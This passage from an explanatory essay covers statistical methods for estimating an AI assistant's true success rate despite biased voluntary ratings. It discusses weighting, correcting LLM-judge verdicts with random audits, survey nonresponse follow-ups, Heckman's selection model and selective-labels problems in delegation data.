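| Ratings for testing | 10 random songs per person | 16 random coats per person |
| Propensities based on | the rating itself | features of the person and the coat |
| Mean squared error, unweighted | 1.891 | 1.202 |
| Mean squared error, weighted | 0.989 | 1.093 |

On a five-star scale, the weights cut the typical miss from about 1.4 stars to 1.0 for songs, and only from 1.10 to 1.05 for coats. The datasets differ in too many ways to say why, but one plausible reason is that the song propensities could depend on the rating. To get them, Schnabel and colleagues used Bayes' rule:

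P(rated | Y = r) = P(Y = r | rated) × P(rated) / P(Y = r)

The self-selected data supply every term on the right-hand side except P(Y = r), the share of all songs, rated or not, that users would give r stars. The researchers set aside 5% of the ratings of random songs, about 2,700, to estimate it. The weights therefore depend on information from outside the self-selected data, and part of the improvement probably comes from that information rather than from the weighting method.

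In the running example, 160 of the 360 ratings are thumbs-up, so the rule gives 44.4% × 3.6% / 80% = 2%, the correct response rate for satisfied users. But the 80% is q, the success rate itself, so these propensities don't help someone who only wants to know q. They are still useful for other purposes. In the Yahoo case, 2,700 random ratings were too few to learn the tastes of 15,400 people, but enough to make 300,000 biased ratings much more useful for learning them. A company that knew r1 and r0 could likewise weight each thumbs-up by 50 and each thumbs-down by 10 when training a reward model.

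Later researchers combined the weights with predictions. *Doubly Robust Joint Learning for Recommendation on Data Missing Not at Random* (2019) trains two models together. One predicts ratings, and the other predicts the size of the first model's errors on missing ratings. The combination did better than earlier methods on four real datasets.

More recent work concentrates on factors missing from the propensity model's data. A friend's recommendation, for example, may make someone more likely both to play a song and to enjoy it. *PUID* notes that when such hidden causes exist, propensities estimated from observed features differ from the true ones. *Addressing Correlated Latent Exogenous Variables in Debiased Recommender Systems* (2025) describes one response, which is to assume that each true propensity lies within a set range around its estimate and to train the recommender against the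 worst case in that range. Like putting bounds on the reporting ratio κ, this has the weakness that someone has to choose the range.

Another approach is to model directly how missingness depends on the outcome. *Boosting prediction with data missing not at random* (2025) warns that the data often can't determine a single answer under this approach, and that assuming specific formulas for both the outcome and whether it is observed makes the result sensitive to a wrong formula. For example, on the Yahoo data, Schnabel and colleagues ran an existing method that models ratings and missingness jointly, and its mean squared error was 2.175, worse than the 1.891 from ignoring the problem. Marlin and Zemel's joint model had done much better, at 1.115, so the choice of formula mattered a great deal.

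### Why an assistant's answers are harder than songs

Thousands of people can rate the same song. Even if only fans have rated it, a recommender can use their ratings to predict the missing ones, and it can estimate how often listeners rate that song. An AI system writes each answer once, for one user. If it writes a patch for one user's invoice export, nobody else will rate that patch, so a model has to estimate the patch's quality and its propensity (the probability that it gets rated) from similar patches.

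Random assignment is also harder to copy. Yahoo could play any song to any listener and get a genuine rating. A company can't ask a random customer whether the invoice patch is satisfactory, because only the developer knows what she needed. It can choose at random which tasks to ask about, but it still has to ask the person who set the task.

Unlike songs, a deployed AI system can also change. When a company releases a new model, the old ratings describe answers that the new model might never give. Weights based on the old response rates will mislead if the new model fails in ways that users complain about less often.

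Finally, the bias may run in a different direction for assistants than for recommender systems. People tend not to rate music and films they dislike, whereas users of an assistant may tend not to rate responses they like. Weights borrowed from recommender research would then shift the estimate in the wrong direction.

### Correcting an LLM judge with a random sample

For an assistant, the most convenient source of predicted outcomes is an LLM judge, since it can read every conversation in the log. Judges make systematic errors, so a company can't simply report their average verdict. Prediction-powered inference, the method that Kawano and colleagues tried on a skewed sample, corrects the average with verdicts from people. It needs an audit sample, meaning tasks drawn at random whose outcomes the company then seeks deliberately:

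estimated q = (average judge verdict on the other tasks) − (average of judge verdict minus user verdict on the audit sample)

Suppose the judge passes 90% of the 10,000 tasks in the running example. The company draws 400 at random and gets the user's verdict on each. The judge passed 360 of them, but only 320 satisfied the user. The judge's pass rate is therefore 10 points too high, and the corrected estimate is 90% − 10% = 80%.

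This is essentially the doubly robust estimator with the judge as m(X) and a propensity of 4% for every task. It is trustworthy because the company set the propensity itself. The company picked the tasks at random, so whether a verdict is in the sample can't depend on what the verdict is. Bias in the judge, however large, therefore doesn't bias the estimate.

A poor judge does make the estimate less precise. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the variance. With a for the share of tasks the judge passes, b for its average excess over users and d for the share of tasks on which judge and user disagree, the variance here is

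a(1 − a)/9,600 + (d − b²)/400

The first term is negligible because the judge has graded so many tasks. The second depends on how often judge and user disagree about individual tasks, including disagreements that cancel out in the average:

| Method | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|
| 400 user verdicts, no judge | ±3.9 points |
| With a judge that disagrees with users on 10% of tasks | ±3.0 points |
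| With a judge that disagrees on 16% | ±3.8 points |
| With a judge that disagrees on 20% | ±4.3 points |

All three judges pass 90% of tasks, which is 10 points too high. With the best judge, 400 verdicts are as informative as about 680 would be without one. The worst judge adds more noise than information, and the company would do better to ignore it and average the 320 and the 80. A refinement that Chen, Lu and colleagues also analyse avoids this problem by reducing the judge's influence when it agrees poorly with users. With the worst judge, it would apply about a third of the usual correction and reach ±3.8 points, hardly better than using no judge.

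*Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) applies the method to search-style rankings and a live product test. It notes that each further example the judge grades reduces the variance without adding bias. However, the number of user verdicts limits this reduction. With only 400 verdicts, the margin would shrink from ±3.0 to just ±2.9 points even if the best judge in the table graded a million tasks.

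Very small audit samples are risky. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) cites evidence that prediction-powered inference sometimes does worse than human labels alone when there are very few of them, and its software does not report judge-based statistics with fewer than 15 human labels. Fifteen is only the minimum for the method to work. In the running example, 15 verdicts would leave a margin of about 15 points even with the best judge.

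The correction also moves the estimate towards whatever the audit measures. If the audit measures user satisfaction, a judge that correctly failed a broken patch will be counted as wrong when the user liked the patch.

### Using a judge with voluntary ratings

The correction goes wrong if the company uses the 360 voluntary ratings in place of a random sample. Suppose the best judge from the table passes every task that satisfied the user and half of those that didn't. It then passes 72% of the voluntarily rated tasks (all 160 with a thumbs-up and 100 of the 200 with a thumbs-down), but only 44% of them got a thumbs-up, so it appears to overstate the satisfaction rate by 28 points. Subtracting 28 points from its 91% pass rate on unrated tasks gives 63%, far below the true 80%.

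The same numbers can still give the correct success rate. The judge failed half of the tasks that drew a thumbs-down. If it also failed half of the tasks where dissatisfied users left no rating, then the 1,000 tasks it failed in the whole log imply 2,000 dissatisfied users and a success rate of 80%. This method uses the voluntary ratings to estimate how often the judge catches a failure, then uses that rate to correct the judge's failure count for the full log. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) makes a similar correction, based on how often judges recognise good and bad answers, but estimates those rates from human-labelled examples. Chen, Lu and colleagues prove that, for random samples, prediction-powered inference is more precise than this kind of correction.

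Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong (2026), in *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data*, develop this idea for ratings that customers choose to give. They assume that, among users with the same outcome and the same known features, the judge's verdict is unrelated to whether the user responded. The judge then serves the same purpose as the seller's feedback in the eBay study, which provided a second opinion on transactions the buyer didn't rate. With a yes-or-no outcome and a judge that can distinguish good from bad at least somewhat, this assumption is enough to identify the success rate. With five-star ratings and a cruder judge, it narrows the range of possible values. In tests built on real customer-service dialogues, the intervals were about 89% narrower than those computed without the judge's scores.

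The assumption can easily be wrong, because glaring failures are easier for a judge to spot and probably also provoke more complaints. Suppose the judge marks as failures 70% of the tasks with a thumbs-down but still only half of all tasks that left users dissatisfied. The calculation would then give about 1,430 dissatisfied users and a success rate of 86%. Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong advise asking the judge about qualities such as correctness and task completion, and keeping the user's history and personality out of the prompt, since these may predict who responds. They also provide a way to calculate how much the interval widens as the assumption is relaxed. The approach improves on simple weighting, but it doesn't replace an audit, because the assumption can't be tested from the observed data.

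### Whether judges can see what users complain about

A judge is most useful for silent tasks if it recognises the failures that users would have complained about. On a closely related question, two research teams have reached different conclusions about whether users' complaints help improve a model's answers.

In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi collected conversations in which a user had criticised an answer. They had GPT-4o-mini write new answers, using either the original request alone or the request and the criticism together, and trained two small language models on 20,000 answers of each kind. GPT-4 graded the results. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions, training on the answers that used the criticism gave better results than training on those that didn't in three of four comparisons. On WildBench, whose questions are longer and harder, it gave worse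 results in all four, in one case scoring 31.8 against 51.7. They concluded that user feedback is noisy as a training signal. One explanation they give is that a model trained to guess at unspoken wishes may follow clear instructions less closely. They were also wary of praise, because some users in one dataset had praised the model for complying with harmful requests.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that the graders are at fault. They had models revise faulty answers with and without the user's feedback, then asked one judge whether each revision had fixed the specific problem. On real conversations, feedback raised the share of fixed problems from 70% to 89% for a large model and from 26% to 53% for a small one. But when a judge compared the two revisions without seeing the feedback, it more often chose the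 revision written without feedback.

The researchers then looked only at cases in which the revision made with feedback had fixed the problem and the revision made without it had not. On real conversations, the judge chose the corrected answer in 34% of 215 cases for the large model and 54% of 274 for the small one. Style seems to be part of the reason the judge often chose the uncorrected answer. Revisions made without feedback more often improved tone and formatting, while those made with it more often changed the substance.

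The figures from real conversations may be unreliable, because an automatic judge also decided which cases were decisive. When people checked a sample of its decisions, their agreement with it was only 0.24, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some of the supposedly corrected answers may not have been corrected, and the judge that preferred the alternative may sometimes have been right.

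The evidence from artificial errors is firmer. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also planted known mistakes in good answers, such as a reversed comparison in code, and agreement on these was 0.81. The judge still chose the corrected answer in only 55% of 205 decisive cases for the large model, compared with 81% of 574 for the small one. When the original answer and the damaged copy were otherwise identical, it chose the original at least 96% of the time. It did worst on problems that a model of similar ability had failed to fix without help.

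Liu, Zhang and Choi's own results partly fit this explanation. In one comparison, a reward model scored the answer that used the criticism higher in only 19% of cases when given just the original request, and in 48% when also given the criticism. The original request alone clearly lacked information the grader needed. But even 48% shows no advantage for using the feedback. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested revisions, not training, so they haven't shown that better grading would reverse the poor WildBench results. There is good evidence that blind spots in the judge are a problem for evaluation, but it is unclear whether they fully explain the earlier finding.

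This means a judge's errors on silent tasks are likely to cluster in failures that only the user could notice, and reading more silent conversations won't reduce them. A complaint in the transcript makes a failure much easier to spot, so a judge that reads complaints will look more accurate on tasks with feedback than it is on silent ones. When measuring the judge's errors, a company should hide the user's later messages from it, or at least give it the same kind of information for every task.

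A random audit still corrects the overall average, because it counts the failures the judge missed as well as those it caught. But the correction applies only to the population and model version that the company audited. Suppose a new version writes more polished answers, and the judge's pass rate rises from 90% to 94%. Under the old correction of 10 points, the success rate appears to rise from 80% to 84%. If the polish has also increased the judge's overestimate to 15 points, the true rate has fallen to 79%, and only a new audit would reveal the decline. The correction also can't turn individual verdicts into reliable training labels, because it estimates how many of the judge's passes were wrong but doesn't identify which ones.

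## Sampling silent users to learn their outcomes

A company can estimate how its 9,640 tasks that received no user feedback turned out by checking a random sample of them. Collecting more data reduces the error of a random sample but not the bias in voluntary ratings, so a few hundred outcomes from randomly chosen tasks can give a more accurate estimate than tens of thousands of volunteered ratings.

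Survey statisticians worked this out for postal questionnaires. Hansen and Hurwitz, in *The Problem of Nonresponse in Sample Surveys* (1946, reprinted in 2004), proposed drawing a random subsample of the people who didn't return the form and sending interviewers to them. Interviews cost far more than stamps, so they also worked out how many of each to use. The estimate combines the two groups by size:

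estimated q = share who responded × their success rate + share who stayed silent × success rate in the subsample

For an AI product, the rating buttons take the place of the postal form. Suppose the company follows up 400 silent tasks, gets a verdict on every one, and finds that 324 of them (81%) satisfied the user. The estimate is

3.6% × 44.4% + 96.4% × 81% = 79.7%

The true rate is 80%. The margin of error is about 4 points and comes entirely from the follow-up, because the company already has the verdicts on the other 360 tasks. The plain average of the ratings was 36 points too low, and the worst-case bounds were 96 points apart.

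The voluntary ratings cover so few tasks here that a random sample of 400 from the whole log would do almost as well. Separating raters from silent users helps more when many people respond. On eBay, where only 32% of the coin buyers stayed silent, following up 400 of the silent buyers would have given a margin of error of under 2 points.

The follow-up also lets the company estimate the reporting ratio κ, which can't be calculated from the ratings alone. If 81% of silent users were satisfied, there were about 7,970 satisfied users in total, of whom 160 left a rating, and 2,030 dissatisfied users, of whom 200 did. The response rates are therefore 2.0% and 9.8%, and κ is 4.9, with a range of about 4 to 6 due to sampling error. The company can use this κ to convert later ratings into success rates until the product, the feedback panel or the users change.

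### When only half of them reply

Hansen and Hurwitz's formula assumes that the interviewers get an answer from everyone in the subsample. Suppose instead that 200 of the 400 users reply, and 162 of those (81%) were satisfied. The repliers are volunteers again, and the success rate depends on what the company assumes about the other 200:

| Assumption about the follow-up | Success rate |
|---|---|
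| Satisfied and dissatisfied users were equally likely to reply | 80%, give or take 5 points |
| Dissatisfied users were between half and twice as likely to reply | 67% to 88% |
| None | 41% to 89% |

The ranges in the last two rows leave out sampling error, which would widen them further. Even so, the range without assumptions is half as wide as it was before the follow-up.

A company with a fixed budget should usually sample fewer tasks and try harder to get a reply about each one. If it samples 800 silent tasks and 45% of the users reply, it gets 360 verdicts, but the range of possible results is 53 points wide if it assumes nothing about the users who didn't reply. If it samples 200 and persuades 90% to reply, it gets only 180 verdicts, and the range narrows to about 10 points. The smaller sample raises the sampling margin from 3.9 points to 5.5, but the higher reply rate removes far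 more uncertainty than that.

### Ways to get a verdict

| Method | Cost | Consent and privacy | Likely distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating request inside the product | Very low, but it interrupts people | Modest, if the company stores only the rating | Misses people who have already left; records a first impression |
| Paid follow-up by email or interview | The payment and staff time | Needs contact details and permission to use them | People forget details, or answer generously because of the payment |
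| Expert review | High: at 20 minutes each, 400 tasks take 133 hours | A stranger reads the conversation and perhaps the files | The expert may not know what the user wanted |
| Check of the finished work | Low once the systems are connected | Needs access to the customer's own records | Covers only work that leaves a trace |

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, has a rating request of the first kind. It asks "How is Claude doing this session?" and stores only the rating, according to Anthropic's *Data usage*. A second question asks whether Anthropic may look at the session transcript. If the user agrees, Anthropic keeps the transcript for up to six months and can't train models on it. This protects users, but analysts can't tell from a rating alone which kinds of task went badly, and the transcripts come only from people who gave a rating and then agreed to share. Customers can also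 make the rating question appear less often or switch it off, so some organisations may be missing from the data altogether.

If a product asks for feedback at random moments, it is more likely to ask during long sessions, and will probably miss a user who quit in frustration after two minutes. The company should sample tasks first and then ask users about them, by email if they have left.

Expert review works well for outcomes that an outsider can verify, such as whether a patch fixes the invoice date. It measures satisfaction poorly because the expert, like the raters in the GAUGE study, has to guess how the user felt.

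Anthropic offers organisations a dashboard that matches Claude Code sessions with the code changes their developers committed and merged. It works only if the organisation installs an app that connects its code repository. A merge also doesn't prove that a change works, since the faulty invoice patch was merged. A better check would be to sample merged changes at random and look for reversals or bug reports a month later.

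A company can use these methods in sequence, applying Hansen and Hurwitz's idea twice. It might send all 400 users a short request, then draw a random 60 from those who ignored it and offer to pay them for a call. But each method has to measure the same outcome. If the company asked some users whether they were satisfied and ran tests on the others' code, it would mix satisfaction with task success.

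### Why a higher response rate can bring more bias

Payments and reminders raise the response rate, which many organisations treat as a measure of quality. A review by the US National Academies cites evidence that nonresponse bias doesn't fall steadily as response rises, including work that the survey researcher Robert Groves published in 2006. In 2008, Groves and Emilia Peytcheva compiled 59 specialised studies and found very little correlation between nonresponse rates and bias. In the same year, a group of survey researchers wrote in *Issues Facing the Field* that nonresponse rates are poor indicators of nonresponse error.

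In April 2020, Norway's statistics agency invited a random sample of 10,000 adults to a survey about the pandemic lockdown, most of them online. *Selection in Surveys* (Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues, 2021) analyses the online group. The researchers had official records of earnings and employment for everyone in this group, whether or not they took part, so they could compare the survey's estimates with the truth.

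The agency randomly gave people a 0%, 1%, 5%, 7% or 10% chance of winning a prepaid card worth about $110 if they completed the survey. The two highest chances brought in more people, but the resulting sample was less representative:

| | No payment | 7% or 10% chance of the card | Everyone invited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the survey | 45.7% | 51.6% | |
| Employed before the lockdown | 63% | 68% | 57% |
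| Average monthly earnings before the lockdown | $3,670 | $4,030 | $3,100 |

The bias was large enough to hide a seven-point fall in employment. In the better-paid group, 58% of participants had a job after the lockdown. An official comparing that with the true figure of 57% before the lockdown would have concluded that employment had held steady. Reweighting by age, sex, schooling and immigration status didn't solve the problem, and in the better-paid group it raised the error in the estimated rate of job loss from 2.1 points to 4.6.

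J-PAL, a research network that publishes guidance on running surveys, changed its advice because of these findings. Low response can still distort results, though. At 90% response, the people left out can't change an average by much, but raising response from 46% to 52% still leaves out about half the people, so the average could be much too high or too low.

### Testing for bias with random payments

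A company usually has no official record of its users' satisfaction, but it can detect bias by assigning payments at random. The paid and unpaid groups are alike before anyone replies, so if replying is unrelated to the outcome, their average answers should match apart from chance. In Norway, 7.5% of unpaid participants had applied for unemployment benefits, compared with 10.4% of participants in the better-paid group.

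By the same figures, 457 of every 1,000 people invited without payment took part, and about 34 of those 457 had applied for benefits. Of every 1,000 offered the better chances of a card, 516 took part, and about 54 of those had applied. If the offer put nobody off, the payment persuaded 59 more people to take part, of whom about 20, or a third, had applied.

It also assumes that the payment didn't change people's answers. Dutz and colleagues checked the answers to two questions against official records. They matched in 98% and 95% of cases, and the rates hardly differed between payment groups. But both questions were factual, and a user who has just received a gift card may describe a mediocre AI response more kindly.

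Matching averages are weaker evidence than differing ones, because the payment may have attracted more people like those who were already replying, or the groups may be too small to show a difference. If 400 unpaid and 500 paid users reply, their satisfaction rates have to differ by more than about 5 points before chance is unlikely to explain the gap. The Becker Friedman Institute notes in a summary of the Norwegian study that the test need not cost extra, because a company can distribute its existing incentive budget at random.

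### How Heckman's model corrects an average

Random payments can also help correct the estimate. James Heckman's *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error* (1979) treats selection as an omitted variable. People differ in their willingness to respond, and if willingness is related to the outcome, leaving it out biases the result. Heckman's method estimates the missing variable and includes it in the analysis.

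The model assumes that a person responds when their willingness passes a threshold, and that willingness and the outcome follow a joint normal distribution. For a group whose members all have the same known features, it implies

average among responders = average among everyone + ρσλ

Here ρ is the correlation between willingness and the outcome, σ is the spread of outcomes, and λ measures how selective the responders are. The value of λ is φ(z)/Φ(z), where Φ(z) is the share of the normal curve below z, φ(z) is the height of the curve at z, and z is the point at which Φ(z) equals the response rate. λ falls towards zero as the response rate approaches 100%.

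Suppose a company asks users to score their last task out of 100. It randomly offers half of them a payment, and 40% of the unpaid users and 60% of the paid users reply. The average scores are 60 and 64. The calculation has four steps:

1. Estimate the probability of responding. With only a random payment to consider, this is 40% or 60%. With more features, the analyst fits a probit model, a regression for yes-or-no outcomes based on the normal curve.
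2. Convert each probability into λ, which gives 0.97 for the unpaid group and 0.64 for the paid group.
3. Regress the scores on λ and any known features. The average rises by 4 points as λ falls by 0.32, so the slope, which estimates ρσ, is about −12.4.
4. Predict the average at λ = 0, where everyone responds. This gives 64 + 12.4 × 0.64, or 72.

Average satisfaction rose as more people replied, so the model predicts even higher satisfaction among those who still haven't. Because λ is an estimate, the uncertainty calculation has to allow for error in it, as the teaching site Method Atlas explains. For a yes-or-no outcome, analysts usually fit both parts of the model together.

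The payment is essential because it changes who responds without changing how the task went. Without it, the company would have a single average of 60 and a single λ, and any slope would fit. Features in the log are poor substitutes. New users may reply less often than old ones and also be less satisfied, and the model can't separate that difference in satisfaction from the effect of selection. If every feature that affects responding can also affect the outcome, the correction depends entirely on the assumed normal curve.

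The payment can't serve this role if it alters the answers. Suppose unpaid responders are perfectly representative, so the true average is 60, and gratitude adds 4 points to the paid users' scores. The data would be the same, so the model's estimate would still be 72. A reminder sent after the task is safer than a redesigned feedback panel, which could also alter the answers. FeedbackGPT's extra tools changed what people wrote as well as how they gave feedback.

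*Accounting for non-response bias using participation incentives and survey design* applies a version of the model to HIV testing in rural South Africa, where many people had no test result. It describes randomised incentives as the ideal variable for the purpose. The survey did not explicitly randomise its food vouchers, but the researchers argue that receiving one was plausibly unrelated to HIV status. They also addressed a common criticism of Heckman's approach by replacing the joint normal distribution with a more flexible one.

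### Why the correction failed in Norway

Dutz and colleagues had the randomly assigned payments that the model requires, yet the model estimated that 83% of people had been employed before the lockdown. The true figure was 57%, and the uncorrected figure from unpaid participants was 63%. Replacing the normal curve with a straight line gave 77%. The worst-case bounds, narrowed slightly by using the random payments, were wide, at 34% to 83%, but contained the true figure.

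The likely reason is that people stay silent in more than one way. Some saw the invitation and declined it, while others never saw it. The researchers separated participants by what had brought them in:

| Group | Share of those invited | Average monthly earnings before the lockdown |
|---|---|---|
| Replied early without payment | 38% | $3,746 |
| Replied early only if offered a good chance of the card | 5% | $6,766 |
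| Replied only after a late reminder | 7% | $3,244 |

The $6,766 figure is imprecise, with a standard error of $1,900, but the same pattern appears in employment. Payment brought in people with higher earnings, perhaps because their time was worth more, and the reminder brought in people with lower earnings. Because Heckman's model used only the payment, it treated the remaining silent people as having even higher earnings than those who responded to payment, although many of them probably resembled the people who needed a reminder.

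Dutz and colleagues then built a model that includes both kinds of silence. It requires an assumption about how many people never saw the invitation, which they set at 40% on the agency's advice. The model's ranges contained the true value for five of the six outcomes, while comparable ranges from the one-dimensional model did so for none. A version with stronger assumptions put earnings before the lockdown between $4,171 and $4,376, still at least a third too high. The researchers chose some of the assumptions to match patterns in this survey, so the model still needs testing on another survey.

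An AI company could improve on the Norwegian design by randomising reminders as well as payments. The Norwegian agency sent its main reminders to everyone who hadn't started the survey. The company could also record whether a request appeared on the user's screen, which would replace the 40% guess with a count. Even then, getting most of the sample to reply is much safer than relying on a model of those who don't.

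### Planning and checking an audit

The sample size depends on the decision the audit has to support. At a success rate near 80%, about 250 verdicts give a margin of 5 points, 400 give 4 points and 1,500 give 2 points. Detecting a change between two versions takes more, about 1,100 verdicts on each for an 80% chance of noticing a fall from 80% to 75%. The company should divide these numbers by the expected reply rate, so getting 400 verdicts at an 80% reply rate requires drawing 500 tasks. Drawing extra tasks restores the number of verdicts but doesn't reduce the bias from users who don't reply.

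Sampling in strata, or separate groups, is mainly useful for small groups that matter. If legal questions make up 5% of tasks, a simple sample of 400 will contain about 20 of them, with a margin of error of 17 or 18 points. Drawing 100 legal tasks and 300 others cuts that margin to 8 points and raises the overall margin only from 3.9 to 4.3. The company must then weight legal tasks back to 5% when computing the overall rate. It should also sample new customer groups and rarely used interfaces separately, because ratings provide the least information about them.

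A new audit is due after a model release, a change to the feedback panel or the arrival of a different group of customers. Between these events, the company could follow up 100 tasks a week. Pooling four weeks of verdicts reduces the margin of error from 8 points for a single week to 4, and the company would notice a sudden problem sooner than with an annual study. It could also use the verdicts to update the correction for an LLM judge.

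An audit sample can become selective even if the original draw was random. Several checks can reveal this:

- **Reply rates.** A falling rate, or different rates for two model versions, means that the audits may no longer be comparable.
- **Known features.** The people who reply should resemble everyone in the draw on account age, task type and conversation length. A match is reassuring only about those features.
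- **Effort.** If 85% of people who reply on the first day were satisfied but only 70% of those who reply after three reminders, the people who never reply probably differ too. Norway's results are a reason not to extend the trend mechanically.
- **Payment groups.** Different answers from randomly paid and unpaid users indicate either selection or an effect of the payment on the answers.
- **Known verdicts.** The company can send the same request to the 360 users who left ratings. If 60% of those who gave a thumbs-up reply but only 40% of those who gave a thumbs-down, the follow-up probably favours satisfied users, although people who leave ratings may not behave like those who don't.

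Staff can also bias the sample by replacing users they can't reach with ones they can, or by dropping users who have switched surveys off. The company should keep these users' tasks in the sample and count them as missing replies, because removing them inflates the reply rate and hides the people the audit failed to reach.

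## Allowing for tasks never delegated and users who left

Suppose the audit gave the company an honest verdict on all 10,000 logged tasks and showed that 80% of them satisfied the user. The company would still know nothing about the work its users kept for themselves, or about how well the assistant would now serve people who gave up on it last spring. This month's log doesn't include that work or those people, so even a random sample of the log will miss both.

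Undelegated tasks are harder to allow for than unrated ones, because the log doesn't show how many there were, what they involved or how likely people were to hand them over.

### How a better system can get a lower score

Take 10,000 tasks that users could hand over in a month, whether or not they do. Of these, 6,000 are easy and 4,000 are hard. At first, users delegate only the easy ones. Then the company releases a better model, word gets around, and users start to delegate half of the hard tasks too:

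| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks delegated | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Successes among them | 5,100 (85%) | 5,400 (90%) |
| Hard tasks delegated | 0 | 2,000 |
| Successes among them | none to count | 1,200 (60%) |
| Success rate in the log | 85% | 82.5% |

Suppose the old model would have succeeded on 30% of the hard tasks if anyone had tried it on them. The new model is then better at both kinds of task, and users get 1,500 more successful results a month. The measured success rate still falls because a quarter of the logged tasks are now hard.

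Splitting the log by difficulty shows the rise from 85% to 90% on easy tasks, but there is no earlier figure for hard ones. Weighting can't supply that figure, because the chance of delegating a hard task was zero in the earlier period.

Weighting becomes possible after the release because users delegated half of the hard tasks. An analyst could count each of those twice and estimate a success rate of 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 60% = 78% for all 10,000 tasks. That estimate is correct only if users chose at random which hard tasks to delegate, but they probably chose the ones that looked most likely to succeed. If the model would have succeeded on only 40% of the other 2,000, the true rate is 74%. Without any assumption about undelegated tasks, the overall rate could be anywhere from 51% to 91% before the release and from 66% to 86% after it. These ranges overlap, so even outcome data on every logged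 task can't prove that the system improved across all the work.

Broad task types can also hide tasks that users never delegate. A log might contain thousands of database tasks even though nobody has ever let the assistant touch live customer records. An analyst who saw only the label "database" would have no reason to suspect that anything was missing.

Estimates of time saved have a similar problem. METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who spends four hours a day writing documents and four writing code changes, with each document or change taking an hour. AI then halves the time for a code change, and the engineer uses the freed time to write eight of them. The old day's work would now take six hours instead of eight, a gain of 33%. The new day's work takes eight hours but would have taken twelve without AI, a gain of 50%. If the engineer divides the day sensibly, the gain in value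 is between the two. A log contains only the tasks in the new mix that people gave to the AI.

Some of those tasks would not have existed without AI. METR (2026) examined eight code changes by one of its staff and judged that the person would have skipped about three and a half of them without AI. The fixed total of 10,000 tasks in the example is therefore a simplification, because the number of tasks people could delegate grows as delegation gets easier.

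### The selective labels problem

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) gave this difficulty its general name. In bail decisions, the paper's example, a court learns whether a defendant would miss a hearing only if the judge releases that person. The recorded outcomes therefore come only from defendants whom judges released, and nobody can check a computer program's predictions about the rest.

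In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) recalls encountering the problem while advising a company that made very small loans. When the program would have refused a loan that the human loan officers had made, D'Amour could check its judgement because the officers had recorded whether the borrower repaid. But there was no repayment record for applicants the officers had refused, so D'Amour couldn't check whether the program would have been right to lend to them.

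Logs from an AI assistant are lopsided in the same way. Because they record the assistant's failures, researchers can use them to identify tasks that a user should have kept, but not tasks that she kept and should have delegated.

Analysts can only put bounds on the outcomes of refused cases. If the program would approve 650 applicants and the officers had turned down 100 of them, the default rate among the 650 is uncertain by about 15 percentage points, however carefully the lender tracks repayments. D'Amour's article comments on work by Ben-Michael and colleagues, who show how a randomised trial helps. If researchers randomly choose which cases come with AI advice, they can measure how much the advice improves people's decisions, even though the outcomes of refused cases stay hidden. The trial also narrows the bounds for a program working alone, because people in one group accept some cases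 that people in the other would have refused.

A company might similarly use the logs of eager delegators to learn about tasks that cautious users keep. But Ben-Michael and colleagues assume that an outcome depends only on the decision, not on how anyone reached it. This is plausible for a loan, since the money is the same whoever approves it, but less so for an AI assistant, because a user who doubts that it can do the job may give it less background and help.

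*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that the usual corrections for selection bias often fail here even when the analyst can see everything the decision-makers saw. It proposes filling in missing outcomes where experts consistently make the same decision, assuming that a consistent decision is correct. For example, if no developer ever delegates changes to live customer records, the analyst would count those tasks as failures. With AI systems this assumption soon goes out of date, because developers' caution may be based on a model that the company has since replaced.

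Delegation has one advantage over bail and lending, where past decisions can't be rerun. A company can often give the assistant a task that somebody has already done by hand and check the result.

### Developers who would not work without AI

METR's experiments on developer productivity show how people's choice of tasks can bias even a randomised study. Developers listed the tasks they planned to do, and METR then assigned each task at random to be done with or without AI. In Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, the researchers explain why they no longer trust this design. Their second study began in August 2025 and, according to METR (2026), covered 57 developers, 143 code repositories and more than 800 tasks. The results look like this beside those of the first study:

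| Developers | Time taken when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First study, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second study, 10 who returned | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second study, 47 new recruits | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both later intervals include zero effect. METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than these figures suggest, because some developers and tasks were missing from the data. Some developers refused to join because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. Of the developers who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks that they did not want to do without AI, though METR thinks only a minority of tasks were affected. One developer avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it.

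People give AI the tasks it is good at, and this biases product logs and METR's experiment in opposite directions. A log leaves out tasks that users expected the AI to do badly, so its success rate is too high. METR's experiment left out tasks that developers were unwilling to do without AI, so its estimate of the speed-up is probably too low.

Other problems arose after random assignment. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If they dropped the most laborious ones, manual work would look faster than it was. Developers found it hard to report their hours when they worked on something else while an AI agent was running. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers less willing to put up with an unwelcome assignment.

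The argument that the result is an underestimate assumes that developers know which tasks AI speeds up, and they are not very good at this. In the first study, they overestimated AI's effect on their working time by an average of 40 percentage points. If their guesses were unrelated to the real speed-up, holding tasks back based on them would not bias the result.

An outside reanalysis suggests that developers' guesses partly predict which tasks AI speeds up more. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) estimated an overall speed-up of 6% from METR's data. The estimate was 12% for tasks on which developers had predicted AI would save at least an hour, and 5% for the others. TFD chose the one-hour cut-off partly because it produced a large difference, and gave no confidence intervals, so this evidence is weak.

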